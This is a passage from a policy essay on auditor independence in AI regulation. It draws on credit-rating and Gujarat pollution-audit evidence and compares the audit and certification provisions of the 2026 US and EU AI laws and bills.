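When developers choose their certifier, the most lenient one may attract the most business. Credit-rating agencies are a precedent. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the financial crisis banks could take a mortgage security to whichever agency would rate it highest. The US commission that investigated the crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

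Competition can make this worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) studied the years when Fitch took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Corporate ratings went up and became worse at predicting default. This is a serious problem for regulatory markets, whose supporters expect competition to improve quality.

Ball has a safeguard against it. If a certifier ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer s a year, the certifier loses its licence with probability q a year, and losing protection costs the developer L. The developer will still choose the lenient certifier if

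s > qL

With a saving of $10 million and a loss of $500 million, the developer would stay away only if it put the chance of revocation above 2%. But that chance may fall as the certifier gains clients. If three of the five leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and the government might hesitate. Similarly, after Arthur Andersen's conviction in 2002 left only four large accounting firms, US prosecutors settled a criminal case against KPMG in 2005 rather than risk losing another.

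The small number of developers creates a second problem, because ARI would limit the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from any one developer. If five equally large developers each hired one verifier and the limit was 20%, a verifier that did no other work would need all five as clients, leaving none for its competitors. ARI's final phase would avoid this by giving each developer two verifiers for each of five kinds of risk, which makes 50 contracts across the five developers.

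Verifiers may depend on developers for free credits as well as fees. When the research group METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models, it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run its tests, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. A developer could refuse future credits to an evaluator it disliked, though METR's use of credits doesn't show that it was lenient toward OpenAI.

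### The audit experiment in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

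- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne particles), when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings were just below the limit. The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories in the new system also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

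Some auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported truthfully where the researchers had assigned and paid them, and falsely where the factory had. The false reports were therefore caused by the auditors' incentives, not by a lack of skilled or honest auditors.

The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements. AI audits would also be harder to check than chimney readings, which an engineer can take again, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safety tests were adequate. Factories cleaned up partly because the regulator could fine them or shut them down, so truthful audits of AI developers would achieve less if bad results carried no penalty.

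Even so, this is the best evidence for any of these remedies, and it suggests a weakness in the Illinois law. A developer there can't tie the auditor's fee to the result, but it still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, which could keep out unqualified firms but wouldn't remove the incentive to please the client. The audit is also narrow, since according to DLA Piper (2026) the auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. ARI would also have examiners judge whether a framework was good enough, because a developer can comply perfectly with a weak one.

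### What the laws and bills of 2026 contain

| Feature | Enacted laws | Bills and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | None in California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act | June draft: preemption only, after three years; ARI: everything, after nine |
| Officials can change the trigger | EU: in both directions | FRONTIER Act: upwards only |
| Dedicated office | EU AI Office; New York's office, which developers pay for | FRONTIER Act: an Under Secretary of Commerce |
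| Public-interest groups | EU and California: consultation | June draft: state attorneys general see audit results and share enforcement |
| Outside checks | Illinois: yearly audit from 2028; California: voluntary verification | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Government assigns the auditor | None | ARI: one of two verifiers for each risk, in its final phase |
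| Certification limits liability | None | Ball: protection from lawsuits over misuse |
| Court review of orders against a model | EU | ARI: within 72 hours, the government must ask a court to extend the order |

California came close to adopting a version of Ball's plan. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow in 2025, as the source of the bill. Fathom says it takes money from philanthropists but not from corporations. In the early version preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write standards for AI audits.

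Legislators removed both. Under the final law, a state agency will designate qualified verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. Verifiers may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. A court may consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to accept its conclusions. AB 1405, the companion law that creates the registry of AI auditors, also sets standards for the auditors' independence, according to CIO Dive.

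The original RAISE Act passed by New York's legislature included an audit requirement, which was removed after months of negotiations. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that the industry heavily influenced those negotiations.
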